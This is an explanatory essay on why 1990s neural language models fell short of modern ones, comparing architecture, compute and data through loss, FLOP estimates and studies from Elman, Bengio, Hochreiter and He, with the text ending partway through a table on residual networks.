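# Why neural networks of the 1990s could not match modern language models: architecture, compute and data as separate causes

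## The question and the measures it needs

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. The models behind today's chatbots are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, trained on a large share of the readable web. By 1990 researchers had already trained neural networks to predict the next word of simple sentences, using backpropagation, the method that laboratories still use. But no network of the 1990s could write a coherent page or answer questions about a page it was given.

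Since the 1990s, researchers have added new parts to the design of the networks, computers have become enormously faster, and far more text has become available in machine-readable form. Because these changes happened over the same few decades, it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from better designs and how much from computing power and text. Answering that takes a few measures, which depend on how a network learns to predict.

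### How a network learns to predict

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, depending on the model. The network turns its input tokens into lists of numbers and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed curve, called the nonlinearity. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and training means finding good values for them.

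One way to train a network is by trial and error, which Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop backpropagation, describes in his lecture for the 2018 Turing Award (*Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*). The program changes one weight slightly, checks whether the network does better, and keeps the change if it does. A network with a million weights needs a separate test for each of them, whereas backpropagation gets the same information for all the weights at once. The network makes a prediction, and the program compares it with the token that came next. The chain rule of calculus then gives the effect on the error of each weight in the last layer, then of each weight in the layer before it, and so on back to the input. The program moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error and goes on to the next batch of text.

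*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made backpropagation famous but did not introduce it. In his lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton (2012) credits the control theorists Bryson and Ho with a linear version in the late 1960s and Paul Werbos with the first proper version in 1974. Researchers in the 1990s therefore already had the basic learning algorithm.

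### Loss and perplexity

Suppose a model has to predict each word after the first in the sentence "the dog chased the cat". The probabilities below are invented.

| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Minus the natural log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | dog | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| the dog | chased | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| the dog chased | the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| the dog chased the | cat | 0.20 | 1.61 |

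The loss is the average of the last column, 2.30. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, here 10. On this sentence the model did as well as one that narrowed the choice to ten equally likely tokens each time. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so how it divided the remaining probability among other tokens makes no difference.

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that gave each token the same probability would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of about 10.8.

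Perplexities are not directly comparable between models that predict different kinds of token. On five-character words, a model that predicts characters with a perplexity of 3 is worse than one that predicts whole words with a perplexity of 100. The character model makes five predictions per word, so its perplexity per word is 3 to the fifth power, or 243. This matters for comparisons across decades because researchers have changed both their vocabularies and their test texts.

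### Counting the work of training

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, estimate it with a short rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. In the forward pass, when the network makes a prediction, it multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations because each layer needs two calculations of the same size. One finds how the error depends on the layer's weights, so that the program can update them, and the other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the signal can pass to the layer below.

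The standard training run in Kaplan and colleagues' study had 250,000 steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 131 billion tokens in all. A run of that length takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP for their largest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Their collection held only about 23 billion tokens, so such a run goes through the text between five and six times, and each repeat adds compute but no new text. By comparison, a hypothetical network with 100,000 parameters that goes ten times through a text of a million tokens needs 6 × 10¹² FLOP, about two hundred million times less.

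FLOP counts the operations in a run, while FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. A computer that sustains a billion operations per second would finish the small run in 100 minutes and the large one in roughly 37,000 years.

The rule is an approximation that Kaplan and colleagues derived for the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all large language models. It also applies to recurrent networks, which read tokens one at a time and carry a fixed-size set of numbers forward, because they too use each weight once per token. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the parameters that translate between tokens and the network's internal numbers, which is harmless when the rest of the network is huge. But in a small, old network with a vocabulary of thousands of words, the output layer can hold most of the weights, so it has to be counted.

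### Putting a design change into units of compute

The drop in loss is an awkward measure of how much a better design helps, because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050 (the scaling exponent), provided that the trainer picks the best model size and has enough text. At that rate, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11 percent, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. A design change that lowers the loss by just 5 percent therefore helps as much as nearly tripling the compute.

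The more useful unit is therefore the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old design needs 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a loss of 3.0 and a new one needs 10¹⁷, the new design has a gain of 10. The research group Epoch AI multiplies this gain by the actual compute to get what it calls "effective compute", so in this example each FLOP spent on the new design counts as ten spent on the old.

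A single figure is accurate only if the gain is the same at every scale, and it may not be. If the new design also has a steeper scaling exponent, its advantage grows with the compute budget. Epoch AI cites a comparison in which the gain of a modern transformer over an LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, rose from 6.3 to 26 as compute grew thirtyfold. The measure also assumes that the old design can reach the target loss. If its loss levels off at 3.2, no amount of compute will bring it to 3.0, and the gain has no finite value. The same can happen when training text runs out, because more compute then only allows more passes over the same text.

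### Four combinations, two of them missing

Design and scale can each be from the 1990s or modern, which gives four cases to compare. "Scale" here means compute, training text and network size together.

| | Old scale | Modern scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Old design** | The networks of the 1990s | Needs an experiment |
| **Modern design** | Needs an experiment or a calculation | The language models of today |

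The historical record includes only 1990s designs trained with 1990s resources and modern designs trained with modern resources. Nobody in 1995 could have trained an old design at modern scale, because the machines and the text did not exist, and nobody had a transformer to try on the machines that did. By the time larger machines arrived, designs had improved, and laboratories with large budgets spend them on the best design they know. Researchers therefore have to create the two missing combinations deliberately, by training an old design with modern resources and a modern design on a 1990s budget (or at least calculating what that budget would have allowed).

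Both empty cells are needed because the effects of design and scale may depend on each other. Suppose the old design has a loss of 5.0 at old scale and 3.8 at modern scale, while the modern design has losses of 4.8 and 2.5. The whole gap, from 5.0 to 2.5, is 2.5. If the design changes first, that change accounts for 0.2 of the gap, or 8 percent. If the scale changes first, the same design change accounts for 1.3, or 52 percent. If the real numbers resemble these invented ones, architecture's share of the gap has no single value and depends on the scale at which the designs are compared.

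Engineers who train a 1990s network today usually use better initial weights and optimisation methods than anyone had at the time, often without thinking of these as part of the design, so few experiments with an "old design at modern scale" use a purely old design.

### The rival explanations

One explanation is that the old networks lacked essential components, of which three are mentioned most often. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction. A normalisation layer rescales the numbers passing through the network to a standard size. Attention gives each position in the text a weighted average of the stored contents of other positions. The transformer combines all three.

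Another explanation is that computers were too slow. Thinking Machines, a supercomputer company of the 1980s, designed its hardware with neural networks in mind, and one of its founders recalls in an interview for Web of Stories that people ran them on it. The machine turned out to be thousands of times too slow to make them work.

A third explanation is a shortage of data, which for language means text. The essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published by Edge, finds that a set of well-known advances in AI came about eighteen years after the key algorithm on average, but less than three years after the key dataset. DeepMind's Atari-playing program of 2015 used a variant of a 23-year-old algorithm and a two-year-old collection of games. The pattern is suggestive but weak evidence about causes, because the essay starts from successes and because people tend to build a large dataset when they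 have machines that can use it. The dates therefore cannot separate the effect of data from that of compute.

In the 1990s, nobody had much reason to expect that scale would help. Other methods worked better on the modest datasets of the time, as Hinton concedes in his slides for *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*. The chief rival was the support vector machine, which learns a single layer of weights on top of fixed features. A researcher who compared the two in 1998 and dropped neural networks was reading the available evidence correctly. *The ups and downs of back propagation* includes a bet from 1995 that shows what was in dispute. Larry Jackel of Bell Labs bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why big networks trained with backpropagation work well on large datasets. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, bet that by 2005 nobody would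 be using such networks. Hinton counts both men as wrong because the limit was practical, a lack of computing power and data. In Sana's podcast interview *Rethinking AI's power and limits*, he says that even those who believed in neural networks had expected computers to become perhaps a hundred times faster, when the real figure was more like a billion.

### Hinton's list

These explanations are compatible, and Hinton said early on that there had been several causes. Gao's teaching slides *A brief history of deep learning* give a version of Hinton's list with four items: the datasets were too small, the computers were too slow, the initial weights were poor, and the networks used the wrong nonlinearity.

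Hinton's own 2012 lecture contains three of the four. Computers, he says there, were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. The networks were also too small, and their initial weights were typically so small that the training signal died out on its way back through the layers. (The signal is multiplied at every layer. If each of ten layers halves it, about a thousandth is left at the end.)

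Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) discuss the nonlinearity in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper on the image classifier that won over most computer vision researchers. Older networks used S-shaped curves, which go flat for large inputs. Where the curve is flat, a change in the input barely changes the output, so almost no training signal gets through. The 2012 network used rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. In a test, a four-layer network with these units reached the same training error several times faster than one with S-shaped units. The researchers add that they could not have experimented with networks as large as theirs using the old units.

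That last remark shows how much the causes overlap. The nonlinearity is a design choice, but its benefit was speed. In the terms above, it had a compute-equivalent gain of several times, and it would also have had a gain in 1990 on any network deep enough to suffer from the problem.

The list is limited evidence about language models. Hinton's figures are rough judgements, and after decades of defending these networks he had every reason to prefer "too small" to "badly designed" as an explanation. He was also thinking mainly of vision and speech, where people have to label the examples. A language model needs no labels, because the next token is the answer, so a shortage of labelled data cannot have held it back, though a shortage of text might have. The list dates from 2012, before residual connections and attention took their present form, so it could not have included them. In the Sana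 interview, recorded after the rise of the transformer, Hinton says that new ideas such as transformers "helped a lot", but that what really mattered was the scale of the data and the computation. He adds that he used to think "make it bigger" was a bit of a cop-out.

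## Elman's 1990 network and the neural language models that followed it

Hinton's complaint that the old networks were too small can be checked, because several of their builders published the sizes. Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, built the best known of these networks. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), he asked whether a network could learn the structure of sentences from word order alone, with no grammar built in.

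Earlier networks usually took in a sequence all at once, with one group of input units for the first item, another for the second and so on. This limited the length of the sequence, and the same pattern produced a completely different input if it started one position later. Elman instead fed in one word at a time, along with a copy of the network's previous hidden-layer activations.

### The simple recurrent network

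Elman describes the design in words and a diagram, which come to two equations:

h(t) = σ(A x(t) + B h(t−1))

o(t) = σ(C h(t))

Here x(t) is the current word, written as 31 numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. The hidden state h(t) has 150 numbers, and the output o(t) has 31. A, B and C are tables of weights, and σ is an S-shaped nonlinear function that runs from 0 to 1.

For each word, the program computes the hidden state from the word and the previous hidden state, whose values all start at 0.5. It computes the outputs and adjusts the weights by backpropagation, then copies the hidden state into a set of "context units" for use with the next word.

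Backpropagation treats the copy of the previous hidden state as ordinary input, so the error at one word never travels back to earlier words. The network is therefore not directly trained to retain a word that will matter five words later. Elman also notes that the memory fades exponentially, because the network applies its activation function to it again at every step. Researchers could send the error further back, but it tends to vanish along the way, a problem that the LSTM addressed in 1997.

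### A language of 29 words

For the main experiment, a program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29 by filling in templates such as "human, verb of eating, food". The results included "woman smash plate" and "cat move". The sentences were joined end to end, with no markers between them, into a stream of 27,534 words. The network went through this stream six times.

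Nobody can predict the next word of such a stream with certainty, so Elman compared the network's outputs with how often each word followed each opening in the sentences, rather than checking whether it got the word right. The average cosine between the outputs and these frequencies was 0.916, where 1 would mean identical proportions. He tested the network on its training sentences, though with so few words and templates the stream must have repeated itself a great deal. The outputs did not have to add up to one, so there is no perplexity to compare with later models.

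Elman's more famous result came from the hidden units. He averaged the hidden state over all occurrences of each word and used a clustering program to group the 29 averages by similarity. The clusters separated verbs from nouns, and verbs that need an object from those that do not. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. The words' input codes contained none of this information, since each code was equally different from every other.

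Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that averaging could produce such groups without any learning, because words of the same class follow similar words. Elman therefore clustered all the individual hidden states as well, and no occurrence of any word landed in another word's branch. In a further test, Elman replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran the trained network without further learning. The average for "zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had held. This test is more open to Plate's objection, because the weights from the input unit for "zog" had never been trained, so the word's position can only have come from the words around it.

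In a follow-up, *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman moved on to sentences with nested relative clauses. These were still artificial, written to answer a question about grammar.

### What the experiment cost

The published sizes are enough to estimate the training compute:

- Weights from input to hidden layer: 31 × 150 = 4,650
- Weights from context units to hidden layer: 150 × 150 = 22,500
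- Weights from hidden layer to output: 150 × 31 = 4,650
- Total: 31,800 weights
- Words processed: 27,534 × 6 = 165,204
- Training compute: 6 × 31,800 × 165,204 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

The factor of 6 is slightly too high here. The error stops at the hidden layer, so the program can skip part of the backward pass, and an exact count gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁰ operations. By either count, the standard run for the largest model in Kaplan and colleagues' study used roughly forty billion times as many.

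Lack of compute did not limit Elman's network. Its outputs were already close to the true frequencies, and there was little more to learn from a language of 29 words. Evidence of what held neural language models back has to come from attempts to model real text.

### Predicting parts of speech

One early attempt came from ATR Interpreting Telephony Research Laboratories in Japan, which wanted to build a telephone system that interprets between languages. Its speech recogniser confused short English words, such as "I" with "by" and "the" with "be". A model of which words are likely to follow others could correct many of these errors.

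In *Neural Network Approach to Word Category Prediction for English Texts*, Nakamura, Maruyama and colleagues made the problem smaller by predicting only the grammatical category of the next word. Their network, NETgram, had no recurrence. Its main version took the categories of the previous two words, passed them through two hidden layers of 16 units each, and scored each of 89 possible categories for the next word.

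The rival was a trigram model, an n-gram model that predicts each item from the two before it. A full table of category trigrams has 89 × 89 × 89 = 704,969 entries, against fewer than 5,000 weights in the network. (The paper prints 5,193, but its own formula gives 4,649. That is also the figure for this design in a technical report, *English Word Category Prediction Based on Neural Network* (Nakamura and Shikano, 1990).)

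Both models trained on sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of English. The recogniser alone got 81.0 percent of the test words right. With help from each model it did better:

| Training sentences | With NETgram (% correct) | With trigram table (% correct) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 86.3 | 85.5 |
| 1,024 | 86.9 | 85.4 |
| 4,096 | 86.9 | 86.6 |
| 30,000 | 87.2 | 87.7 |

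The network led when text was scarce and fell behind when there was more. The differences are small. The test had only 1,347 words, all from one speaker, so half a percentage point is about seven words. A plausible reason is that a table with hundreds of thousands of entries can keep storing new information as text is added, while a network with 4,649 weights can store little more.

The network's early lead was also partly due to a weak baseline. The plain trigram table assigned zero probability to any sequence missing from its training text. When Nakamura and Shikano blended in predictions from pairs of categories, the trigram model predicted categories about as well as the network did.

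The ATR researchers say only that training time was considerable. An earlier paper, Nakamura and Shikano's *A Study of English Word Category Prediction Based on Neural Networks*, describes a method of adjusting the step size during training that made the simplest version train 4.3 times faster. The team also tried a network with three words of context, but it did hardly better than the one with two. They estimated that a clear improvement would need far more than 16,000 sentences, and they stopped there because they had neither the text nor the computing time.

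### Compressing newspapers

A few years later, Schmidhuber and Heil, in *Predictive Coding with Neural Nets*, used a network to compress text files. A network that predicts text can help compress it because a standard coding method gives shorter codes to characters with higher predicted probability. A character with probability *p* takes close to log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the size of the compressed file measures the same thing as the loss, in different units.

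Their network predicted the next character from the previous five, using an alphabet of 80 characters. It had 430 hidden units and about 207,000 weights. It was trained for 25 passes on 40 articles from the newspaper *Münchner Merkur*, each 10,000 to 20,000 characters long. This training required roughly 2 × 10¹³ FLOP, several hundred times Elman's figure, or less if the program skipped multiplications by zero. *Fast Text Compression with Neural Networks* (Mahoney, 2000) reports that it took days on an HP 700 workstation.

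On unseen articles from the same newspaper, the network shrank files by a factor of 2.72, compared with 2.29 for the common compression program gzip. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.7 per character. But the network was about a thousand times slower than standard methods.

The comparison somewhat favored the network, which had been trained on 40 articles in the house style of the *Merkur*, whereas gzip starts each file with no prior data. On articles from another newspaper, the network's lead narrowed to 2.25 against 2.03. Gzip also gives up some compression for speed. The strongest compressors of the time included the PPM family (prediction by partial match), which are character n-gram models: they predict each character from counts of what followed the last few characters before. In Mahoney's tests on *Alice in Wonderland*, a PPM program from 1993 made a file 24 percent smaller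 than gzip did. Schmidhuber and Heil's network beat gzip by 16 percent on *Merkur* articles. The texts differ too much to settle which was better, but these results give no evidence that the network beat good models based on character counts.

Mahoney's own network was fast enough to be practical because it closely resembled an n-gram model, with learned weights in place of a formula for combining the counts. It had about four million inputs, each standing for a particular recent context of one to five characters, and no hidden layer. Only about five connections were active at any moment. It compressed *Alice* in 26 seconds on an ordinary PC of the time and came within 4 percent of the best PPM program.

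### Bengio's network

The first neural word-prediction model to beat strong n-gram models on ordinary text came at the end of the period. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2000), Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent reported an improvement over a state-of-the-art trigram model. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues at the University of Montreal published a fuller account in a 2003 journal paper of the same title.

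They argued that n-gram counts treat every word as unrelated to every other. A model trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should assign a higher probability to "A dog was running in a room" for having seen the first sentence. Their network therefore represents each word by a feature vector, a list of between 30 and 100 numbers, and learns these vectors together with its other parameters. Words used in similar ways end up with similar vectors, so what the network learns about one carries over to the others.

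To predict a word, the network looks up the vectors of the previous few words and joins them into one long list, *x*. It then computes a score for every word in the vocabulary:

y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx)

H and d determine the input to the hidden layer, tanh is another S-shaped curve, and U connects the hidden layer to the output. W optionally connects the word vectors directly to the scores, and b adjusts each score for how common the word is. The probability of word *i* is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all words. Unlike Elman's outputs, these probabilities always add up to one.

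Bengio and colleagues tested the model on two collections. From the Brown Corpus they took 800,000 words for training, with a vocabulary of 16,383. From Associated Press news of 1995 and 1996 they took 14 million, with a vocabulary of 17,964. These are the perplexities on unseen text:

| Model | Brown | AP News |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpolated trigram | 336 | 132 |
| Kneser-Ney trigram | 323 | 127 |
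| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 321 | 117 |
| Best n-gram model of any kind | 312 | 117 |
| Neural network alone | 276 | not reported |
| Neural network averaged with a trigram | 252 | 109 |

"A Neural Probabilistic Language Model" reports an advantage of 24 percent on Brown and 8 percent on AP News. These figures are for the network averaged with a trigram, and they measure how far the n-gram model's perplexity was above the mixture's. Relative to the n-gram model, the mixture cut perplexity by 19 and 7 percent, which lowered the loss by about 0.21 and 0.07 nats. On Brown, the network alone still beat the n-gram model by 12 percent. Averaging helped every time, which means that the network and the trigram made different errors.

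The network's advantage shrank on the larger collection for two reasons. First, the n-gram models got better. With 14 million words, a 5-gram model had enough text to make use of its longer context, whereas on Brown it barely improved on a trigram. Second, the network had not finished learning. Brown had so little text that the researchers had to stop training early, after 10 to 20 passes, to prevent the network from fitting accidents of the training text. They saw no sign of that problem on AP News, but they had only enough computing power for five passes, which took about three weeks on 40 processors.

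Nearly all that computing went into the output layer, which took 99.7 percent of the arithmetic in the AP News network. The network has to score all 17,964 words before it can give a probability to any of them, whereas a trigram model can look up the probability of a single word. Bengio and colleagues had already made training a hundred times faster for a variant of the model by estimating the training signal from a sample of words.

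### Why counting was hard to beat

An n-gram model without smoothing is crude, because most valid word sequences never appear in its training text. The Brown vocabulary allows more than four trillion three-word sequences, but 800,000 words of text can contain at most 800,000 of them. Smoothing corrects for this by taking a little probability from the sequences that did occur and spreading it over those that did not.

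The interpolated trigram in Bengio and colleagues' comparison mixes four predictions of the next word: one from the last two words, one from the last word, one from the overall frequency of each word, and one that gives every word the same probability. The first prediction gets most of the weight when the last two words have often occurred together, and less when the pair is rare.

Kneser-Ney smoothing improves the estimate that an n-gram model falls back on when it has no useful context. The word "Kong" may be frequent in a newspaper, but it nearly always follows "Hong", so it is a bad guess in such cases. Kneser-Ney therefore counts how many different words each word has followed, rather than how often it has occurred. N-gram models, the rival to neural networks, were also improving throughout the decade. Chen and Goodman, in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*,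 introduced two smoothing methods that beat the existing ones. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, later found an interpolated form of Kneser-Ney to be the best smoothing method in every situation tested.

At the scale of the 1990s, counting word sequences had two large advantages over training a neural network. It needed only one pass through the text and almost no arithmetic, so anyone with more text could use it. The model also grew with the text, because each new sequence added an entry to the table. A network of that time had to represent everything it learned about context in 60 or 100 hidden units, because a bigger one would have taken months to train.

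In return, the network could draw on similarities between words and use longer contexts. Similarity matters most for rare sequences, which smoothing already handled tolerably well. Goodman found that the gains from longer n-grams level off at sequences of about five words and stop altogether at seven. But the neural models on real text hardly went further. NETgram used the previous two or three words, Schmidhuber and Heil's network five characters, and Bengio's at most five words. None of them kept Elman's recurrence, which in principle had no such limit.

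### The sizes side by side

The AP News network had about 11.9 million parameters. About 1.8 million of these were word vectors, which the network only looked up, so about 10.1 million were used in the arithmetic. Training made five passes through 14 million words, or 70 million words in total. At 6 FLOP per parameter per word, this took about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI did not publish its training compute, but Kaplan and colleagues' standard run on a model of that size, also at OpenAI, gives the likely scale. The developers of current frontier models publish neither parameter counts nor training token counts. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* gives a round-number estimate of around 10²⁶ FLOP for a model such as Claude Opus.

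| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed, counting repeats | Training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elman, 1990 | 31,800 | 165,204 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2003 (AP News) | 11.9 million | 70 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| GPT-2, 2019 (scale of a comparable run) | 1.5 billion | 131 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Frontier model, 2026 | not published | not published | about 10²⁶ |

Each model used very roughly a hundred thousand times the compute of the one above it. The first two increases took thirteen and sixteen years, and the last took seven.

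## Residual connections and the problem of depth

The networks in that table differ in depth as well as size. Elman's and Bengio's each had one hidden layer, while the largest GPT-2 stacks 48 blocks, each with an attention layer and a small feed-forward network. In the 1990s, extra layers mostly made networks harder to train. Recurrent networks had the same problem because a network that reads 20 words applies its hidden layer 20 times in a row, so the training signal has to pass back through 20 layers. Sepp Hochreiter explained the problem in his 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich.

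### Why the training signal fades

Elman's network computes its hidden state as h(t) = σ(A x(t) + B h(t−1)). Suppose it predicts word t badly because of something it failed to store q words earlier. To correct this, the program needs to know how the error E depends on that earlier hidden state. (Elman's own program cut the signal off before it got that far.) The chain rule gives a product with one factor per step:

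∂E/∂h(t−q) = ∂E/∂h(t) · J(t) · J(t−1) · … · J(t−q+1)

Each J is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the previous hidden state affects each number in the current one. In this network, J is the weight table B with each row multiplied by the slope of σ at that row's unit.

With a single hidden unit, J is one number, the slope times the feedback weight. The standard S-shaped curve, the logistic sigmoid σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), has slope σ(1 − σ), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 only when the output is one half. The table shows how much of the signal remains if the unit stays at that steepest point throughout.

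| Feedback weight | Factor per step | Left after 5 steps | Left after 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.00098 | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 3.1 | 87 |

With a weight of 1, less than a trillionth of the signal survives 20 steps. Bigger weights don't solve this, because they push the unit onto the flat part of its curve. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) point out in *Long Short-Term Memory* that the slope then falls faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it magnifies the signals from distant and recent words equally, so the recent words still dominate.

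In a network with many units, the signal travels back along many paths at once, so the arithmetic is less simple. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's bound guarantees exponential decay only if every weight is smaller than 4 divided by the number of units, which is about 0.027 for Elman's 150 hidden units. Above that limit, the signal may persist, or it may grow out of control, as it does in the last row of the table.

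### The experiments of 1994

In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) published a very similar analysis, with experiments on a memory task about as small as they could make it. The first few values of a sequence determine which of two classes it belongs to, the rest are random noise, and the network has to give the class at the end.

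They reduced the network to one unit that feeds back into itself through a tanh curve, whose maximum slope is 1. If the feedback weight is above 1, the unit has two stable states, one positive and one negative, and can hold one bit for as long as the noise stays small. So a solution exists, and training only had to find the weight and suitable values for the first three inputs. On sequences of 20 steps, training rarely succeeded when the noise was strong or the starting weight small. They then started from a weight of 1.25, which already gives two stable states, but success became extremely rare as they made the sequences longer.

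They also compared six training methods on this task and two others, with networks of at most five units. Ordinary backpropagation got worse as the sequences grew, and so did two refinements that adjust the step size to the curvature of the error. Simulated annealing, which tries random changes and does not use the gradient, did well on all three tasks but took at least ten times as long as the other methods.

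Their theory explains the failure. To hold a bit against noise, the unit has to be in a state where small disturbances shrink from one step to the next. The Jacobian that shrinks these disturbances on the way forward also multiplies the training signal on the way back, so the signal shrinks too. A network of this kind can therefore have a robust memory or a usable training signal over long spans, but not both.

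Hochreiter and Schmidhuber later solved many test problems of this kind faster than the methods of 1994 had, by drawing all the weights at random until the network worked. By this measure the tasks were very easy, so success on them is poor evidence for any method, and backpropagation's failure on them is more striking. Bengio and colleagues did not claim that recurrent networks were untrainable, and noted that starting with short sequences helps a good deal.

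### The LSTM's additive memory

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's solution was to fix the factor at exactly 1. A unit does this if its curve is a straight line and its feedback weight is 1, in which case it simply keeps its value. They called this the "constant error carrousel". By itself it works badly, because the same incoming weight has to let useful inputs in and keep later, irrelevant ones out, and there is a similar conflict on the way out. The LSTM therefore adds two gates, which are units with outputs between 0 and 1:

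i(t) = σ(weighted sum of the network's activations at t−1)

o(t) = σ(another such sum)

s(t) = s(t−1) + i(t) · g(t)

y(t) = o(t) · k(s(t))

Here s is the stored value, which starts at 0, and g(t) is the candidate for storage, a third weighted sum passed through an S-shaped curve. The input gate i controls how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate o controls how much of the stored value reaches the rest of the network. The function k only rescales the stored value.

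The third line matters most because it carries the old value into the new one by plain addition, without applying a weight or a nonlinear function to it. The derivative of s(t) with respect to s(t−1) along this path is therefore 1, and the derivative across 1,000 steps is also 1. (The gates also depend on earlier activations, which would add other terms, but the 1997 training method drops them.) Later versions of the LSTM have a forget gate that multiplies s(t−1) by a number between 0 and 1, so the signal shrinks again, but at a rate the network learns.

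In Hochreiter's article *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, a network reads one of two sequences that differ only in their first and last symbols. To predict the last symbol, it has to remember the first:

| Method | Steps to remember | Successful trials | Training sequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time recurrent learning | 4 | 78% | 1,043,000 |
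| Real-time recurrent learning | 10 | 0% | gave up after 5,000,000 |
| Backpropagation through time | 100 | 0% | gave up after 5,000,000 |
| LSTM | 100 | 100% | 5,040 |

Real-time recurrent learning computes the same gradient in another way. The networks in the last two rows were almost the same size, at about 10,400 and 10,500 weights. By the rule from the first section, training the LSTM took about 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, roughly as much as Elman's experiment. The older network was trained on a thousand times as many sequences and still failed. On a harder task with random symbols in between, the LSTM learned to connect symbols 1,000 steps apart after 49,000 sequences.

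Architecture mattered a great deal here, even at the scale of the 1990s, but the inventors designed the tasks to require only long memory. In ordinary text, most of what helps predict the next word is close by, as the success of n-gram models shows, so a longer memory helps much less there than in these tasks.

### From time steps to layers

Bengio and colleagues noted in 1994 that a recurrent network unrolled in time is a very deep network whose layers share their weights. The LSTM's remedy can therefore be applied across layers instead of time steps.

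A plain layer computes y = H(x), and the signal going back through it picks up the factor H′(x). A residual layer computes

y = x + F(x)

and its derivative is 1 + F′(x). When x is a list of numbers, the 1 becomes the identity table and F′ a Jacobian, but the idea is the same. Suppose that each layer's own slope is 0.1. Twenty plain layers multiply the signal by 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, whereas twenty residual layers multiply it by 1.1²⁰, about 6.7. If the slope is −0.1 instead, the residual factor is 0.9²⁰, or 0.12. The addition is not a guarantee, since a slope of −1 would cancel the signal completely and large positive slopes would make it explode. It moves the starting point from near 0 to near 1, and small corrections then do little harm.

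The name "residual" refers to the correction that F has to learn, which is H(x) − x if the best output is H(x). If no correction is useful, the layer's weights can be zero, and its input passes through unchanged.

### Twenty layers against fifty-six

Residual connections became standard because of an experiment on images. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) first trained plain networks, without residual connections, of 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The 56-layer network had a higher final error than the 20-layer one on both the training and test images. The researchers published these results only as curves, but they mention that a plain 110-layer network had an error above 60 percent.

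They then added a shortcut around every pair of layers. The shortcuts have no parameters, so each residual network had exactly the same depth, width and number of weights as its plain counterpart. Now more layers helped:

| Layers in the residual network | CIFAR-10 test error |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 8.75% |
| 32 | 7.51% |
| 44 | 7.17% |
| 56 | 6.97% |
| 110 | 6.43% |
| 1,202 | 7.93% |

Overfitting cannot explain the failure of the plain networks. A network that overfits does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, but the deep plain network did worse than the shallow one on the training examples too. It could have done at least as well. If 20 of its layers had been copies of the shallow network's layers and the other 36 had passed their input through unchanged, the two networks would have given identical answers. Training did not find this solution. The 1,202-layer network in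 the last row of the table did overfit. Its training error was below 0.1 percent, but it did worse on new images than the 110-layer network.

On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, He and colleagues published figures for all four combinations of design and depth:

| Error on ImageNet | Plain | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

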